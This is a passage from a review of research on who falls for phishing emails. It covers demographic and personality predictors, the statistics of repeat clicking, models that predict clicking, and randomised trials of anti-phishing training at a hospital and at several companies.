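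In the three workforces above, which totalled about 23,000 employees, gender mattered little or not at all. At the Dutch municipality, men and women did not differ significantly on either email. At George Mason, men clicked slightly more overall, but after adjustment for other factors the difference remained only for the credit card email, where women's odds of clicking were about 0.8 times men's. Lain and colleagues found no effect of gender by itself, but women were more susceptible than men among office staff who used computers for varied work, and less susceptible among branch staff who mostly used one program. Most branch staff were women, and branch staff clicked more, so comparing men and women without accounting for job would have made part of the job difference look like a gender difference.

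The most striking contrary figure comes from Halevi and colleagues (2013), who found that 53% of women and 14% of men fell for a phishing email. Tornblad, Jones and colleagues, in *Characteristics that Predict Phishing Susceptibility*, cite it as a sign that the difference between women and men may be large. But according to Baki and Verma's table, only 17 of the study's 100 participants were women, so the 53% represents nine people and has a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 74%.

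### The five main personality traits

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five traits: conscientiousness, agreeableness, extraversion, openness to experience and emotional stability. Employers rarely have scores for these traits, so the large workforce studies usually leave them out. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller groups who agreed to fill in a questionnaire.

One of the larger tests had 1,000 online participants sort emails into phishing and genuine. According to Staloch (2023), in *Younger, more extroverted, and more agreeable individuals are more vulnerable to email*, Sarno and colleagues found that conscientious and emotionally stable people were less vulnerable, while extraverted and agreeable people were more vulnerable. The proposed explanations, that extraverts may take more risks and agreeable people may be slower to suspect or criticise, are plausible.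 However, participants knew that some of the emails were fake, which removes much of the difficulty for anyone who is slow to suspect.

Tornblad and colleagues list conflicting studies for three of the five personality traits. Halevi and colleagues (2015) found that people who fell for a scam were more conscientious than those who did not, while Frauenstein and Flowerday (2020) found conscientious people less susceptible on social networks, apparently because they relied less on quick judgments. Alseadon (2014) found extraverted people and open people more susceptible. Pattinson and colleagues (2012) found that, among participants who did not know the study was about phishing, extraverted people and open people handled phishing better than others.

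Agreeableness and emotional stability look like more consistent predictors, but there is little evidence on them. Halevi and colleagues (2013) found a link between emotional instability and susceptibility only among the 17 women in their study.

Trust in other people is more directly connected to deception, since a trusting person should need less evidence that a sender is genuine. Tornblad and colleagues cite three studies in which trusting people were more susceptible. Wright and Marett (2010) found no effect of trust but did find that people who were suspicious of humanity were less susceptible. Workman (2008) found that people inclined to obey authority were more susceptible. These traits presumably matter most when the lure relies on them. Obedience, for example, should predict compliance with a fake order from a manager better than it predicts clicks on a parcel notice.

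### Cognitive reflection and willingness to share data

The cognitive reflection test measures whether people check the first answer that occurs to them. In one of its three questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, though ten comes to mind first. People who check their answer may also be more likely to check where an email came from.

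In *Phishing, Data-Disclosure and The Cognitive Reflection Test*, Tjostheim gave the three-question test to three national samples in Norway, with 1,148, 1,405 and 1,290 people. Between 12% and 15% of each sample reported misuse of a payment card or identity theft in the previous year. Each extra correct answer multiplied the odds of such a report by 0.68 in the first survey and 0.75 in the other two, with age and several other factors held constant. At a ratio of 0.75, a person with an 18% chance of reporting misuse or theft with no correct answers would have about an 8% chance with three.

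The surveys also asked people whether the researchers could combine their earlier answers with their Facebook profiles. Tjostheim reports that those who agreed were more likely to have suffered misuse or theft. The coefficients imply that their odds were two to four times as high, although the table has the labels for agreeing and refusing reversed, presumably by mistake. *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing* (2024) extended the work to five national surveys and again found that both measures predicted the outcome.

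Tjostheim counts people who reported card misuse or identity theft as having fallen for phishing, but a thief can get a card number from a hacked shop without deceiving the cardholder. People who share data freely may also have more of it stolen, even if they never believe a fraudulent message. The surveys are therefore good evidence that cognitive reflection and data sharing correlate with some kind of victimisation, but weaker evidence that they predict compliance.

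Studies that showed people actual phishing messages are smaller and less consistent. Butavicius and colleagues tested 121 students and found that reflection scores correlated at about −0.3 with willingness to judge a phishing link safe, and at −0.23 for spear phishing. These correlations correspond to roughly 9% and 5% of the variance. Petraityte and colleagues showed 100 university students and staff fake QR codes. Reflective people were less likely to follow the link, but only if they did not know the purpose of the test. In contrast, Parsons and colleagues (2019) found that among 985 people, those who scored higher on the reflection test were more susceptible. They also found that people who described themselves as impulsive were less susceptible, whereas Sarno and colleagues found that impulsive people misclassified more phishing emails.

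Tjostheim recommends including the test in realistic phishing experiments. An organisation that already sends simulated phishing emails could do this with little extra effort by asking staff the three questions well before the first email.

### Knowledge, confidence and email habits

Technical knowledge has the most consistent record of any personal factor. Of the 26 studies of background knowledge that Baki and Verma list, 19 found that it helped, six found no effect and one found that people with formal IT training did worse. The pooled effect fell just short of significance, but it drew on at most six studies. The measures differ so much that it is unclear what the studies have in common. They include hours of computer use, self-rated skill, being a lecturer rather than a student and, in a study of children, having an email or Facebook account.

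Specific knowledge appears to help more than general knowledge. Downs and colleagues (2007) found that people who could define phishing were less likely to fall for it, but knowing about cookies and viruses made no difference. At George Mason University, employees of the engineering and science colleges clicked about as often as other employees.

An experiment by Jagatic and colleagues (2007) suggests that knowing how to inspect a web address does little to protect people who see no reason to inspect it. Students of science and technology subjects were less susceptible than others to ordinary phishing, but science students were the most susceptible group when the message seemed to come from a friend.

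Confidence could reflect real skill or stop people from checking, and it is unclear from the evidence which matters more. Jensen and colleagues (2017) found that people who were confident with computers were better at detecting phishing. Research cited by Tjostheim found that people with poor reflection scores greatly overestimated how well they had done. Sarno and colleagues found that impulsive people were less confident in their judgments, which suggests that they were partly aware of their weakness.

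Results for email habits are also mixed. Vishwanath and colleagues linked heavy email loads to responding to phishing, but Musuva and colleagues (2019) found that people who received many emails were less susceptible. The people most at risk in the 2019 study were those who responded most readily to the emails they received. This makes sense because someone can receive hundreds of messages a day and ignore nearly all of them. Williams and Polage (2019) found no effect of habitual email use among 178 people.

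### Job role and tenure

A person's job determines which emails they expect and how quickly they have to act on them, so it ought to affect susceptibility. Lain and colleagues sorted their company's employees into three groups. Office staff used computers all day for varied tasks, branch staff mostly used a single sales program, and others, such as the leaders of delivery teams, rarely used a computer. Branch staff clicked significantly more than the other two groups, which did not differ from each other, so experience with computers cannot fully explain the result. Lain and colleagues suggest that branch staff may handle more email than people who rarely use computers, and that those people may find any message suspicious. This effect was also small, explaining about 0.15% of the variance.

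At George Mason, adjunct faculty, who teach part-time or on short contracts, clicked most on the helpdesk email. Full-time faculty had about 0.6 times the adjuncts' odds of clicking on it. The two groups did not differ significantly on the parcel email. Adjuncts may know less about how the university's real helpdesk writes to people, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

New employees might be vulnerable for the same reason, and Taib and colleagues found that they performed worst. Bullée and colleagues (2017) also found, among 593 people, that those with longer service were less susceptible. But at the Dutch municipality, people with more than ten years' service entered their login details in response to the Teams email more often than average. Long-serving staff are usually older, and older staff did worse on that email. Age and tenure were tested separately, so it is unclear which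 was responsible. On the gift email, tenure made no significant difference.

### Why the findings conflict

Findings on age conflict partly because many studies used students, whose ages barely vary. Participants in the study by Moody and colleagues (2017) had a mean age of 20.5 years (standard deviation 2.4), so its finding of no age effect is not evidence about workers in their fifties. One of the nine studies that found younger people more susceptible compared children aged 8 to 13, so its result may not apply to adults.

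The statistical method also affects whether a study finds an age effect. A correlation measures a straight-line relationship, so it can be near zero if the youngest and oldest people both click more than those in the middle, as they did on the credit card email at George Mason.

The choice of lure probably causes more of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues (2019) compared 158 people in two groups with average ages of about 22 and 62. The younger group was most susceptible to scarcity and the older group to reciprocity. Researchers who sent only a limited-time offer could therefore conclude that young people are at risk, while those who sent only a free gift could conclude that older people are. With one message per person, researchers cannot distinguish a generally susceptible group from one that the message happened to suit.

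Testing many variables at once produces false findings. Tornblad and colleagues list 32 predictors, drawn from the significant results in each paper. A study that tested 32 unrelated traits with no real effect would still have about an 81% chance of finding at least one significant at the usual 5% level. The Dutch municipality's analysis included more than twenty tests. Its finding that age predicted who would fall for both emails was barely significant (the test statistic was 23.83 and the threshold was 23.69), so it deserves little weight.

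Part of the confusion arises because reviews contradict each other about the same studies. Baki and Verma report that people who spent more time on computers did better in the study by Parsons and colleagues (2019), but Tornblad and colleagues report that they did worse. The two reviews also disagree about the effect of internet use in the study by Moody and colleagues. Tjostheim contradicts Tornblad and colleagues on what appears to be the same experiment on cognitive reflection, by Kumaraguru and colleagues (2007). Some tests are scored by susceptibility and others by detection, so a reviewer can easily reverse the direction of an effect. It is therefore safer to check the original paper before relying on one of these predictors.

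### Clicking at work and losing money

Even if age reliably predicted who clicks on phishing links at work, it might not predict who loses money to fraud, because the two groups may not be alike. A Dutch national survey found that 2% of people aged 15 or over had fallen for a fraudulent message or call in the year to 2021, but only 0.8% had lost money.

In Tjostheim's surveys, younger adults reported more card misuse and identity theft. In the second and third surveys, the odds fell by about 2% with each extra year of age. The pattern was reversed in the Dutch municipality's first email and in most of the George Mason results. Tornblad and colleagues cite work by Whitty (2019) on victims of online fraud as evidence that older adults may be more susceptible.

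The Norwegian analysis stopped at age 69, and workplace studies include few retired people, so neither covers the oldest targets. Financial harm also depends on the size of each loss, which isn't measured by click rates or by surveys that only record whether someone was cheated. Younger people could be cheated more often while older people, who tend to have more savings, lose more each time.

### From group averages to individuals

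A real difference between groups can be almost useless for predicting which individuals will click. Suppose an organisation sends the same simulated phishing email to two groups of 5,000 employees, and 10% of one group and 13% of the other click.

| | Clicked | Did not click |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 4,500 |
| Group B | 650 | 4,350 |

If the groups were the same, a gap this large would arise by chance only about three times in a million. A paper could fairly report a highly significant effect, with an odds ratio of 1.34.

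Suppose the security team tries to predict who will click by flagging everyone in Group B. It flags 5,000 people, of whom 4,350 (87%) do not click. It catches 650 of the 1,150 clickers (57%), while flagging half the staff at random would catch 50%. The best guess about any single employee in either group is that they will not click.

If one clicker and one non-clicker were picked at random, someone guessing which was which from their groups, and tossing a coin if both came from the same group, would be right 54% of the time. Group membership explains 0.2% of the variance in clicking, close to the figures for age and type of computer use in the company study. Ten unrelated traits of the same strength would together explain only about 2%.

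As with lures, a difference that explains little of the variance may still matter across a large organisation. But an attacker would gain little by targeting only Group B. Sending 5,000 emails to that group would produce 650 clicks, compared with 575 from a random half of the staff. By contrast, changing the lure raised the click rate as much as seventeenfold at the hospital in San Diego.

Traits might predict better if researchers measured them well and matched them to the lure. For example, they could test whether trusting people are especially likely to believe a message from a supposed friend. For now, an employee's record of clicking on phishing emails is more informative than the details in a personnel file. In Li and colleagues' models, having clicked on an earlier email predicted another click better than age, gender or job did.

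## Whether the same people keep complying

UC San Diego Health sent each staff member one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Ho and colleagues report that 56% of the 19,789 people clicked at least once, 25.9% at least twice, 9.8% at least three times and 3.5% at least four times. One person clicked on every email.

Some people would click repeatedly even if everyone were equally likely to click, just as a few people who toss a coin eight times get seven heads. Repeated clicking alone therefore doesn't show that the hospital has a group of persistently careless staff. Only counts that depart from what chance would produce are evidence that people differ in how likely they are to click.

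The average click rate was about 12%. Suppose that every person had a 12% chance of clicking on every email, and that no click affected any other. The share of people with a given number of clicks would then be:

- No clicks: 0.88⁸ = 0.360, so 64.0% would click at least once.
- One click: 8 × 0.12 × 0.88⁷ = 0.392, so 24.8% would click at least twice.
- Two clicks: 28 × 0.12² × 0.88⁶ = 0.187, so 6.1% would click at least three times.
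- Three clicks: 56 × 0.12³ × 0.88⁵ = 0.051, so 1.0% would click at least four times.

| Clicks in eight emails | Hospital staff | Everyone at 12% | Four in five at 8%, one in five at 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 56.0% | 64.0% | 57.5% |
| At least two | 25.9% | 24.8% | 24.4% |
| At least three | 9.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| At least four | 3.5% | 1.0% | 3.4% |

The hospital had more people at both extremes than chance would produce. About 44% never clicked, compared with an expected 36%, and roughly 690 people clicked four times or more, compared with an expected 190 or so. Differences between the lures do not explain this. If each email kept its real click rate but everyone were equally likely to click on it, about 66% of staff would click at least once, 25% at least twice, 5.5% at least three times and 0.7% at least four times, which is even further from the observed results. Staff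 must have differed in some way that lasted from one email to the next.

The last column gives an idea of how much they differed, using an invented workforce in which four-fifths of people have an 8% chance of clicking on any email and the rest have a 28% chance. The average is still 12%, and the counts are close to the hospital's. Many other mixtures would also fit, including a smooth spread with no separate groups, so the counts aren't evidence that repeat clickers are a distinct type of person.

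In this invented workforce, risky people are three and a half times as likely to click as everyone else. Yet knowing who they were would explain only about 6% of the variance in clicking, close to the 6.6% that the choice of lure explained at the hospital. Someone who had clicked on four or more of the eight emails would have about a 27% chance of clicking on the next one, compared with about 9% for someone who had clicked on none. Even the person with the worst record would therefore probably not click on the next email. Ho and colleagues also found that hundreds of people who had avoided seven emails clicked on the eighth.

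Lain and colleagues found results closer to chance in their company study. If every employee had a 5.67% chance of clicking on each of eight emails, 37% would click at least once and 7% at least twice. The real figures were 32.1% and 9.8%. But two-thirds of the employees saw warnings on the suspicious emails, and those employees clicked about a third as often as the rest. Employees who saw no warnings would therefore make up most of the repeat clickers even if everyone were equally easy to fool. Allowing for the warnings changes the figures expected by chance to about 35% and 8%, which removes more than a third of the gap between the expected and real figures.

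Clay Posey and Matthew Canham's 2021 paper *Phishing for Long Tails* found that a minority of users account for most clicks. Chance alone can produce some of this concentration, so it is weaker evidence of lasting differences between people than it seems. If everyone at the hospital had been equally likely to click, the 25% who happened to click at least twice would still have produced 59% of the clicks. Actually, 26% of staff produced about 68%.

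Posey and Canham also found that some users never click and tend to report phishing. Someone could easily avoid clicking on a few emails by luck, but reporting seems to be a lasting habit. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, 42.6% of people who had reported one email reported the next, compared with 4.1% of those who had not. Part of this gap may be because some people did not know the report button existed.

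### Lasting tendencies and the effect of a click

Stable differences between people would produce more repeat clickers than chance predicts, and so would state dependence, in which clicking once makes a person more likely to click again. If one click leads to another, preventing one would also prevent later ones. A stable tendency calls for lasting protection, and it is also more likely to affect how a person responds to attacks unrelated to the employer's exercises.

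Hydari and colleagues tried to separate the two, using the university's records of its 17 campaigns. Each employee received about ten emails on average, which gave 173,499 pairs of consecutive emails. They started with the difference in click rates, which were 20.0% after a click and 9.3% otherwise. A previous click explains about 1.3% of the variance in whether an employee clicks on the next email. This is very little, though it is roughly eight times the share that age explained in the company study.

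The raw gap of nearly 11 points does not separate the two explanations, so Hydari and colleagues first used weighting to do so. For each email, they estimated the employee's chance of clicking from basic facts such as job and department, then estimated it again with the employee's record of clicks and reports included. They took the ratio of the two estimates for each email and multiplied these ratios across the person's emails so far to get the weight.

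Suppose two employees each have an estimated 10% chance of clicking from the basic facts, but including their records changes the estimates to 25% for one and 8% for the other. If both click, the employee with the worse record gets a weight of 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 and the other gets 0.10/0.08 = 1.25. After weighting, people who clicked have similar records to people who didn't, so their records no longer explain differences in what the two groups do next.

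Weighting can only balance characteristics the university recorded. To account for lasting tendencies, the researchers also added indicators of each person's underlying risk to the model, including whether they had clicked on their first email, how many emails they had received, and their department and job status. An unweighted version of the model can also include a term for each employee that captures any lasting tendency the indicators miss. Standard software cannot combine this term with the weights, so the weighted estimate adjusts for lasting tendencies using the indicators alone.

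| Adjustment | Estimated effect of a click on the chance of clicking next time |
|---|---|
| Neither | 11.6 points |
| Past behaviour, by weighting | 9.8 points |
| Stable differences | 1.4 points |
| Both, without the personal term | 7.1 points |

Hydari and colleagues treat 1.4 and 7.1 points as the lower and upper bounds on state dependence. Their estimate that stable differences between people may account for 85–90% of the apparent effect of a click uses the lower bound. At the upper bound, state dependence would account for about 60% of the unadjusted 11.6 points, so stable differences would not explain most repeat clicking.

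The lower end still seems more believable. Weighting alone reduced the estimate, so the rise from 1.4 to 7.1 probably comes from losing the personal term, which leaves some stable differences between people in the result. Hydari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

A more familiar method, comparing each employee's clicks with that employee's own average, would have given the opposite answer because of a statistical artefact. It suggests that a click makes the next one 8.8 percentage points less likely. With only about ten emails per person, a click on one email noticeably raises the average, so the person's record on the other emails looks better by comparison. A security team could mistake the result for proof that its training works.

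Everyone who clicked also saw a teaching page, so the estimates measure the combined effect of the click and the page. An employer would have to withhold the page from some clickers to separate the two effects. In the combined model, a click also raised the chance of reporting the next email by 0.8 points. Clicking and reporting can both rise if fewer people ignore the email.

### Similar cues in successive emails

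The effect of a click depended on how much the next email resembled the last. Hydari and colleagues recorded which of five cues each email used: authority, urgency, money, curiosity and references to the organisation's affairs. They measured similarity by dividing the number of cues two emails shared by the number that appeared in either. If one email uses authority and urgency and another uses urgency and curiosity, they share one cue out of three, so their similarity is 0.33.

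A click on one email raised the chance of a click on the next by 4.1 percentage points when the two shared no cues, 7.0 points at the average similarity of 0.475, and 11.1 points when their cues were identical. A click also raised the chance of reporting the next email, by about 1.8 points when the two shared no cues and hardly at all when they were very similar.

These estimates come from the model behind the upper bound, so all of them may be too high. They also may not be evidence of state dependence, because a person who is always vulnerable to urgent messages will tend to click on two urgent emails in a row even if the first click had no effect on them. The model accounts for a general tendency to click but not for a lasting weakness for one kind of email. Hydari and colleagues themselves describe susceptibility as several distinct vulnerabilities rather than a single trait.

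The pattern is useful for prediction whatever its cause. A person's click record seems to best predict how they will respond to emails like those already in it, and to be less useful for predicting their response to a new kind of deception. This evidence comes from only 17 emails at one university, though, and one researcher initially coded the cues before the others checked the coding.

Repeat clicking was more common after emails that imitated routine transactions or demanded urgent action than after emails that relied on curiosity or authority. Hydari and colleagues suggest that people may find some tricks easier to recognise on reflection.

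### The design of the teaching page

Some of the teaching pages marked suspicious details in the email, some marked them on the fake web page, some urged the reader to report phishing, and some dealt with the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited.

When the page had none of these features, clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 6.2 percentage points. The effect fell to 1.3 points if the page addressed emotions or shortcuts, and to nearly zero if it also urged reporting. Marking suspicious details in the email slightly increased repeat clicking.

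The difference was largest for emails about the organisation's own affairs. Clicking one of these raised the chance of another click by 13.0 points if the page did not address emotions or shortcuts, and by 2.6 points if it did.

An organisation might reasonably try the more successful designs, but these results do not establish that the design caused the difference. The university attached one page to each email instead of assigning pages at random. Every page that addressed emotions or shortcuts followed an email that used curiosity, and repeat clicking was less common after those emails anyway, so the difference may be due to the emails rather than the pages.

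The same caution applies to the time people spent on the page. Among those who stayed for 20 to 290 seconds, a click raised the chance of another by 8.0 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for those who left within ten seconds or let the page time out. Hydari and colleagues suggest that clicking emboldens people, because the only consequence is a friendly page. The university's security team had reached a similar view, since it wanted stiffer penalties for persistent clickers. This explanation fits the numbers, but the same difference would appear if people who read whatever a link leads to were also more likely to follow links.

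### What repeat clickers have in common

Canham and colleagues looked for traits that distinguish repeat clickers from other people at a university. Repeat clickers spent less time working online but checked their email more often. They had a lower need for cognition, meaning they enjoyed effortful thinking less. They were more inclined to believe that their own actions determine what happens to them.

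Checking email often may matter only because it gives people more chances to click. The other differences are harder to interpret, partly because the study sent only four phishing emails. At a click rate of 12%, about 7% of people would click on at least two of the four by chance alone. A group of repeat clickers chosen this way will include many people who were just unlucky, which tends to hide real differences.

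Stable differences in susceptibility may come from people's work situations rather than their personalities. Hydari and colleagues summarise a study by Wright and colleagues (2023) of 133 employees in 15 workgroups at a university. People were more susceptible if their workgroup was under greater time pressure or if they relied heavily on formal IT support, and less susceptible if they were central to their network of work colleagues. Someone who stays in a hurried team for four years will look persistently vulnerable in the click log, but might become less susceptible after moving to another team.

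Whatever the cause, the tendency can persist even after training. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Gordon and colleagues of employees who had failed at least five phishing simulations in two years. Their employer required them to complete intensive training, but they still failed the next five simulations more often than their coworkers did.

### Models that predict who will click

Several research groups have combined many predictors in a single model. *The Phishing Funnel Model* (Abbasi, Dobolyi and colleagues, 2021) uses facts about the user, the threat and the protective software to predict how far a person will go with a phishing website: visiting it, browsing it, believing it is legitimate, and intending to do business with it. Abbasi and colleagues tested the model on 1,278 employees and 49,373 interactions. In a later intervention study, employees whose warnings depended on the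 model's predictions interacted with phishing less than those who received ordinary warnings.

The intervention study tested whether the predictions were useful, which makes this work more persuasive than a good accuracy score alone would. The data also included about 39 interactions per employee, far more than a year of monthly simulations would provide. But the model predicts what a particular person will do with a particular site. Its success at that does not show that it could rank employees by risk before anyone knew what the next attack looked like.

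Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigation of Phishing Susceptibility with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tried to predict clicking from personal characteristics alone. They used data from 504 George Mason University employees who had completed a survey before receiving the three simulated phishing emails in Li and colleagues' study. The 17 predictors included age, job, impulsivity, stress, and how often people said they checked links. The researchers trained a neural network on 80% of the group and tested it on the other 20%.

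The network classified 78% of the unseen people correctly. Since 121 of the 504 had clicked, a rule that predicted nobody would click would have been right about 76% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure here, and recall and precision are more useful. Recall, the share of actual clickers that the model flags, was 71%, compared with zero for the rule that flags nobody. Precision, the share of flagged people who had clicked, was 57%.

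These results look much better than those of an earlier model of the same population by Greitzer and colleagues, which had a recall of 17% and a precision of 11% on one of the emails. Fan and colleagues caution that the two are not directly comparable, because the earlier model left out behavioural factors. The new test was also very small. It covered about 100 people, of whom perhaps 24 had clicked, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The test also applied the model to new people but not to new emails, so it doesn't measure how well the model would predict responses to a different lure.

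Fan and colleagues also used the model to give individual advice. For one employee whose predicted chance of clicking was 100%, they estimated that always checking for a secure web connection would reduce it to 79%. Both numbers are unreliable because the researchers had balanced the training data by removing many of the non-clickers, which raised the model's average prediction to 56%, more than twice the share of people who had clicked. The advice would also help only if the habit itself protects people, and it may just be more common among those who are careful in other ways.

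In *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors*, Formisano, Gentile and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,086 people into risk categories using a phishing-detection task. Vulnerable participants decided faster than resilient ones, and people who described themselves as impulsive also responded faster. But most participants fell into the high-risk category, which may describe the public fairly but would not help a security team decide whom to protect first.

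### False alarms among the riskiest tenth

Even a perfect model of people's tendencies would raise many false alarms. Suppose the invented workforce from the start of the section has 10,000 employees, of whom 2,000 have a 28% chance of clicking on any email and 8,000 have an 8% chance. About 1,200 of them will click on the next email. If a model with everyone's true risk flags 1,000 people, all from the riskier group, about 720 of those flagged won't click.

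| | Click | Do not click |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (1,000) | 280 | 720 |
| Not flagged (9,000) | 920 | 8,080 |

The model is more useful than flagging 1,000 people at random, which would catch only 120 clickers. But 72% of the people it flags don't click, and it misses 77% of all clickers. Assuming that people's tendency to click varies smoothly, in a way that fits the hospital's counts, gives almost the same result, with about 31% of the riskiest tenth clicking. Fan and colleagues report a higher precision, 57%, partly because more of their group clicked (24% over a three-email campaign).

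Real security teams have less information. If the university in Hydari and colleagues' study had flagged everyone who clicked on the previous email, it would have flagged about 125 of every 1,000 people. About 25 of those 125 would have clicked on the next email, and so would 81 of the people it had not flagged.

Over eight emails, 93% of the flagged employees in the invented workforce would click at least once, so nearly all the alarms would eventually prove correct. But almost half of the employees with an 8% risk of clicking on each email would also click at least once. A list of risky staff may be a sensible guide to who should get stricter mail filtering, which does little harm if the list is wrong about someone, but it is a poor basis for discipline.

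An attacker who had the perfect list could raise the click rate from 12% to 28%. The hospital's vacation-policy email had a slightly higher click rate without such a list.

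## What randomised trials of phishing training found

Employers usually train staff who click on simulated phishing emails, and UC San Diego Health used its eight months of test emails to find out whether this works. Ho and colleagues report that the hospital randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups of just under 4,000. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary "page not found" error. Those in the other four groups learned that they had failed a phishing test and saw one of four training pages. The pages were either static text or an interactive exercise with questions, and their advice was either generic or about the email that had just fooled the employee.

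Everyone stayed in the same group throughout. Each group included subgroups for each of the four orders in which the lures were sent, so the effect of an unusually tempting email in one month could not be mistaken for a failure of training.

### A gain of one or two points

The odds of clicking were 9.5% lower in the trained groups than in the control group (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), after adjusting for the lure, the month, the order of emails and each person's earlier clicks. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Ho and colleagues describe trained staff as 9.5% less likely to click, but the probability of clicking fell by less than that. The control group's click rate was 13.8%, with each of the ten lures weighted equally. Cutting the odds by 9.5% lowers that rate to 12.6%, a fall of 1.1 percentage points, or about 8%.

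The raw click rates show a slightly larger gap of 1.7 points. The model adjusts for earlier clicks, which training may itself have reduced, so its estimate may leave out part of the benefit. But the raw rates are also flawed, since two control subgroups are each missing a month of data because of the faulty mail setting. Training probably lowers the click rate by between one and two points.

The benefit of training varied with the lure. On the evacuation-plan email, 8.6% of trained staff clicked, compared with 11.7% of the control group. On the vacation-policy email, the most successful lure, the rates were 30.8% and 31.0%, so training would have barely hindered an attacker who sent only that email.

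The hospital also requires all staff to take an online security course every year, with material from KnowBe4. The course had no control group, so Ho and colleagues tested whether people who had taken it recently clicked less. The odds ratio for clicking was 0.998 for each additional 30 days since completion (95% interval 0.996 to 1.000), which amounts to a fall of about 2% in the odds over a year. Earlier studies had found that gains on security quizzes disappear within one to five months, so if the course had reduced clicking, the odds should have risen as its effect wore off. The result does not exclude a lasting benefit shared by everyone at the hospital.

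### What people did with the teaching page

| Group | Average click rate over ten lures | Page visits lasting 0 seconds | Median visit | Visits completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.8% | – | – | – |
| Generic, static | 12.2% | 39.7% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| Generic, interactive | 11.9% | 51.3% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| Adapted to the email, static | 12.0% | 37.3% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
| Adapted to the email, interactive | 12.1% | 44.3% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

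People completed 24% of visits, which meant pressing a button at the end of the material. Software that blocks scripts may account for some of the zero-second visits, but more than three-quarters of all visits lasted under a minute. Ho and colleagues found no sign that people were tiring of the material, since the completion rate was 23% on first visits and 24% on later ones. This is a weak test because only people who clicked more than once had later visits.

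The four formats produced nearly identical click rates. Adapting the advice to the email or adding an exercise made no visible difference to the group as a whole, as one would expect if few people read the page.

In these figures, "trained" employees are those who would have been shown a training page if they fell for a simulated phishing email, whether or not they ever did. UC San Diego's news release, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, obscures this by describing a comparison between employees who had completed the embedded training and employees who had not. About 10% of staff had clicked by the end of the first month and 56% by the end of the eighth. If that share rose steadily, only about 30% of the trained groups had seen a page before a typical later email. A gain of one or two percentage points across everyone in those groups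 could therefore mean a gain of four to six points among those who had seen a page.

### Finished exercises and repeated pages

Ho and colleagues also compared people within the trained groups by how they had used the page. Those who had completed at least one interactive exercise had 0.809 times the odds of clicking on a later email. Completing a static page made no significant difference, and each further static page completed multiplied the odds by 1.185.

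At a click rate of 12%, the first ratio would lower a person's risk to about 10% and the second would raise it to about 14%. The hospital assigned the pages at random, but people decided for themselves whether to finish them, and someone who finishes a security exercise may already be more careful than a colleague who closes it. The estimate of harm from static pages has a similar problem, because only people who keep clicking can complete several. The model adjusts for the number of earlier clicks, but two people with the same number may still differ in how easily they are fooled.

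Ho and colleagues argue that selection cannot fully explain why people who finished the exercise did better. If careful people were simply more likely to finish training, those who finished static pages should also do better, and they don't. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because finishing the exercise meant answering every question, while finishing a static page meant only scrolling down and pressing a button. People who finished the exercise were therefore probably more conscientious than those who finished a static page. The randomised comparison did not show that either format was better, but so few people finished the exercise that it could easily have missed a real benefit.

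### More mistakes after training in the 15-month study

In the 15-month company study by Lain and colleagues, half of the 14,733 employees saw a training page if they took a dangerous action such as submitting a password, and the other half saw no page. The page pointed out what they should have noticed and offered tips, a video and quizzes, all voluntary.

The half with training did worse. They clicked 3,593 times and took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 3,087 clicks and 2,155 dangerous actions in the other half. The rate of dangerous actions per email was about 4.6% with training and 3.7% without.

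Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. They sent a questionnaire to 1,000 employees and received 151 complete responses. Among those who remembered the page, 43% said seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% agreed the company was protecting them from bad emails. These answers fit the explanation, but they come from a small group of volunteers, and feeling safe does not necessarily make people careless.

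The size of the effect is also odd. The page appeared only after an employee's first dangerous action, so it cannot have influenced who took one. In all, 3,747 employees did. If they were split evenly between the two halves of the trial, those with training took about 860 further dangerous actions and those without took about 280. Chance could make the split slightly uneven, but the page would still have had to more than double the number of further dangerous actions. That is hard to believe of a page people were free to ignore, and the number of employees who clicked on two or more emails was only about a quarter higher with training (801 against 647). The study is good evidence that this kind of page did not help, but weaker evidence that such pages do harm. The San Diego trial, which used similar static pages, found a small benefit.

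### Content, reminders and threats

A training page teaches people about phishing, reminds them that it exists, and lets them know that someone noticed their mistake. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate these effects at a Swiss company with about 60,000 employees. They randomly assigned 4,554 employees to nine groups, and each person received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks.

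Some groups saw a training page immediately after submitting a password. Others received an email the next morning asking them to complete the training within seven days. A third treatment, which the researchers call a deterrent, was an email warning that a second failure would mean mandatory training, with the employee's manager copied. The table shows how many people who made one mistake made another.

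| What followed a first mistake | People who made one | Made at least one more |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 31.5% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.9% |
| Warning email, no training page | 136 | 15.4% |
| Training page at once and warning email | 143 | 14.0% |
| Email the next day requiring training | 146 | 13.7% |

The warning email gave no advice about spotting phishing, but it worked at least as well as the training page, and adding the page to the email made little difference. Lain and colleagues conclude that training works as a periodic reminder and that its content adds nothing.

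Their interviews with 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two of the three tests, support this. Almost none had read the training material. Some lacked time, and others closed the page as soon as they realised the email had been a test. The few who did read it said they already knew the advice, and most of those interviewed could describe the usual warning signs. Several valued the tests as reminders about phishing. A few misunderstood the page and thought the company's IT systems had just stopped a real attack, which gives some support to the earlier idea about false security.

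These results don't show whether people became more careful because they remembered phishing or because they did not want to be caught again. No group received a plain reminder, as the researchers acknowledge. Apart from the combined treatment, the two treatments with the lowest repeat rates both involved the employee's boss. In one, managers received copies of the warnings, and in the other, supervisors enforced the next-day training.

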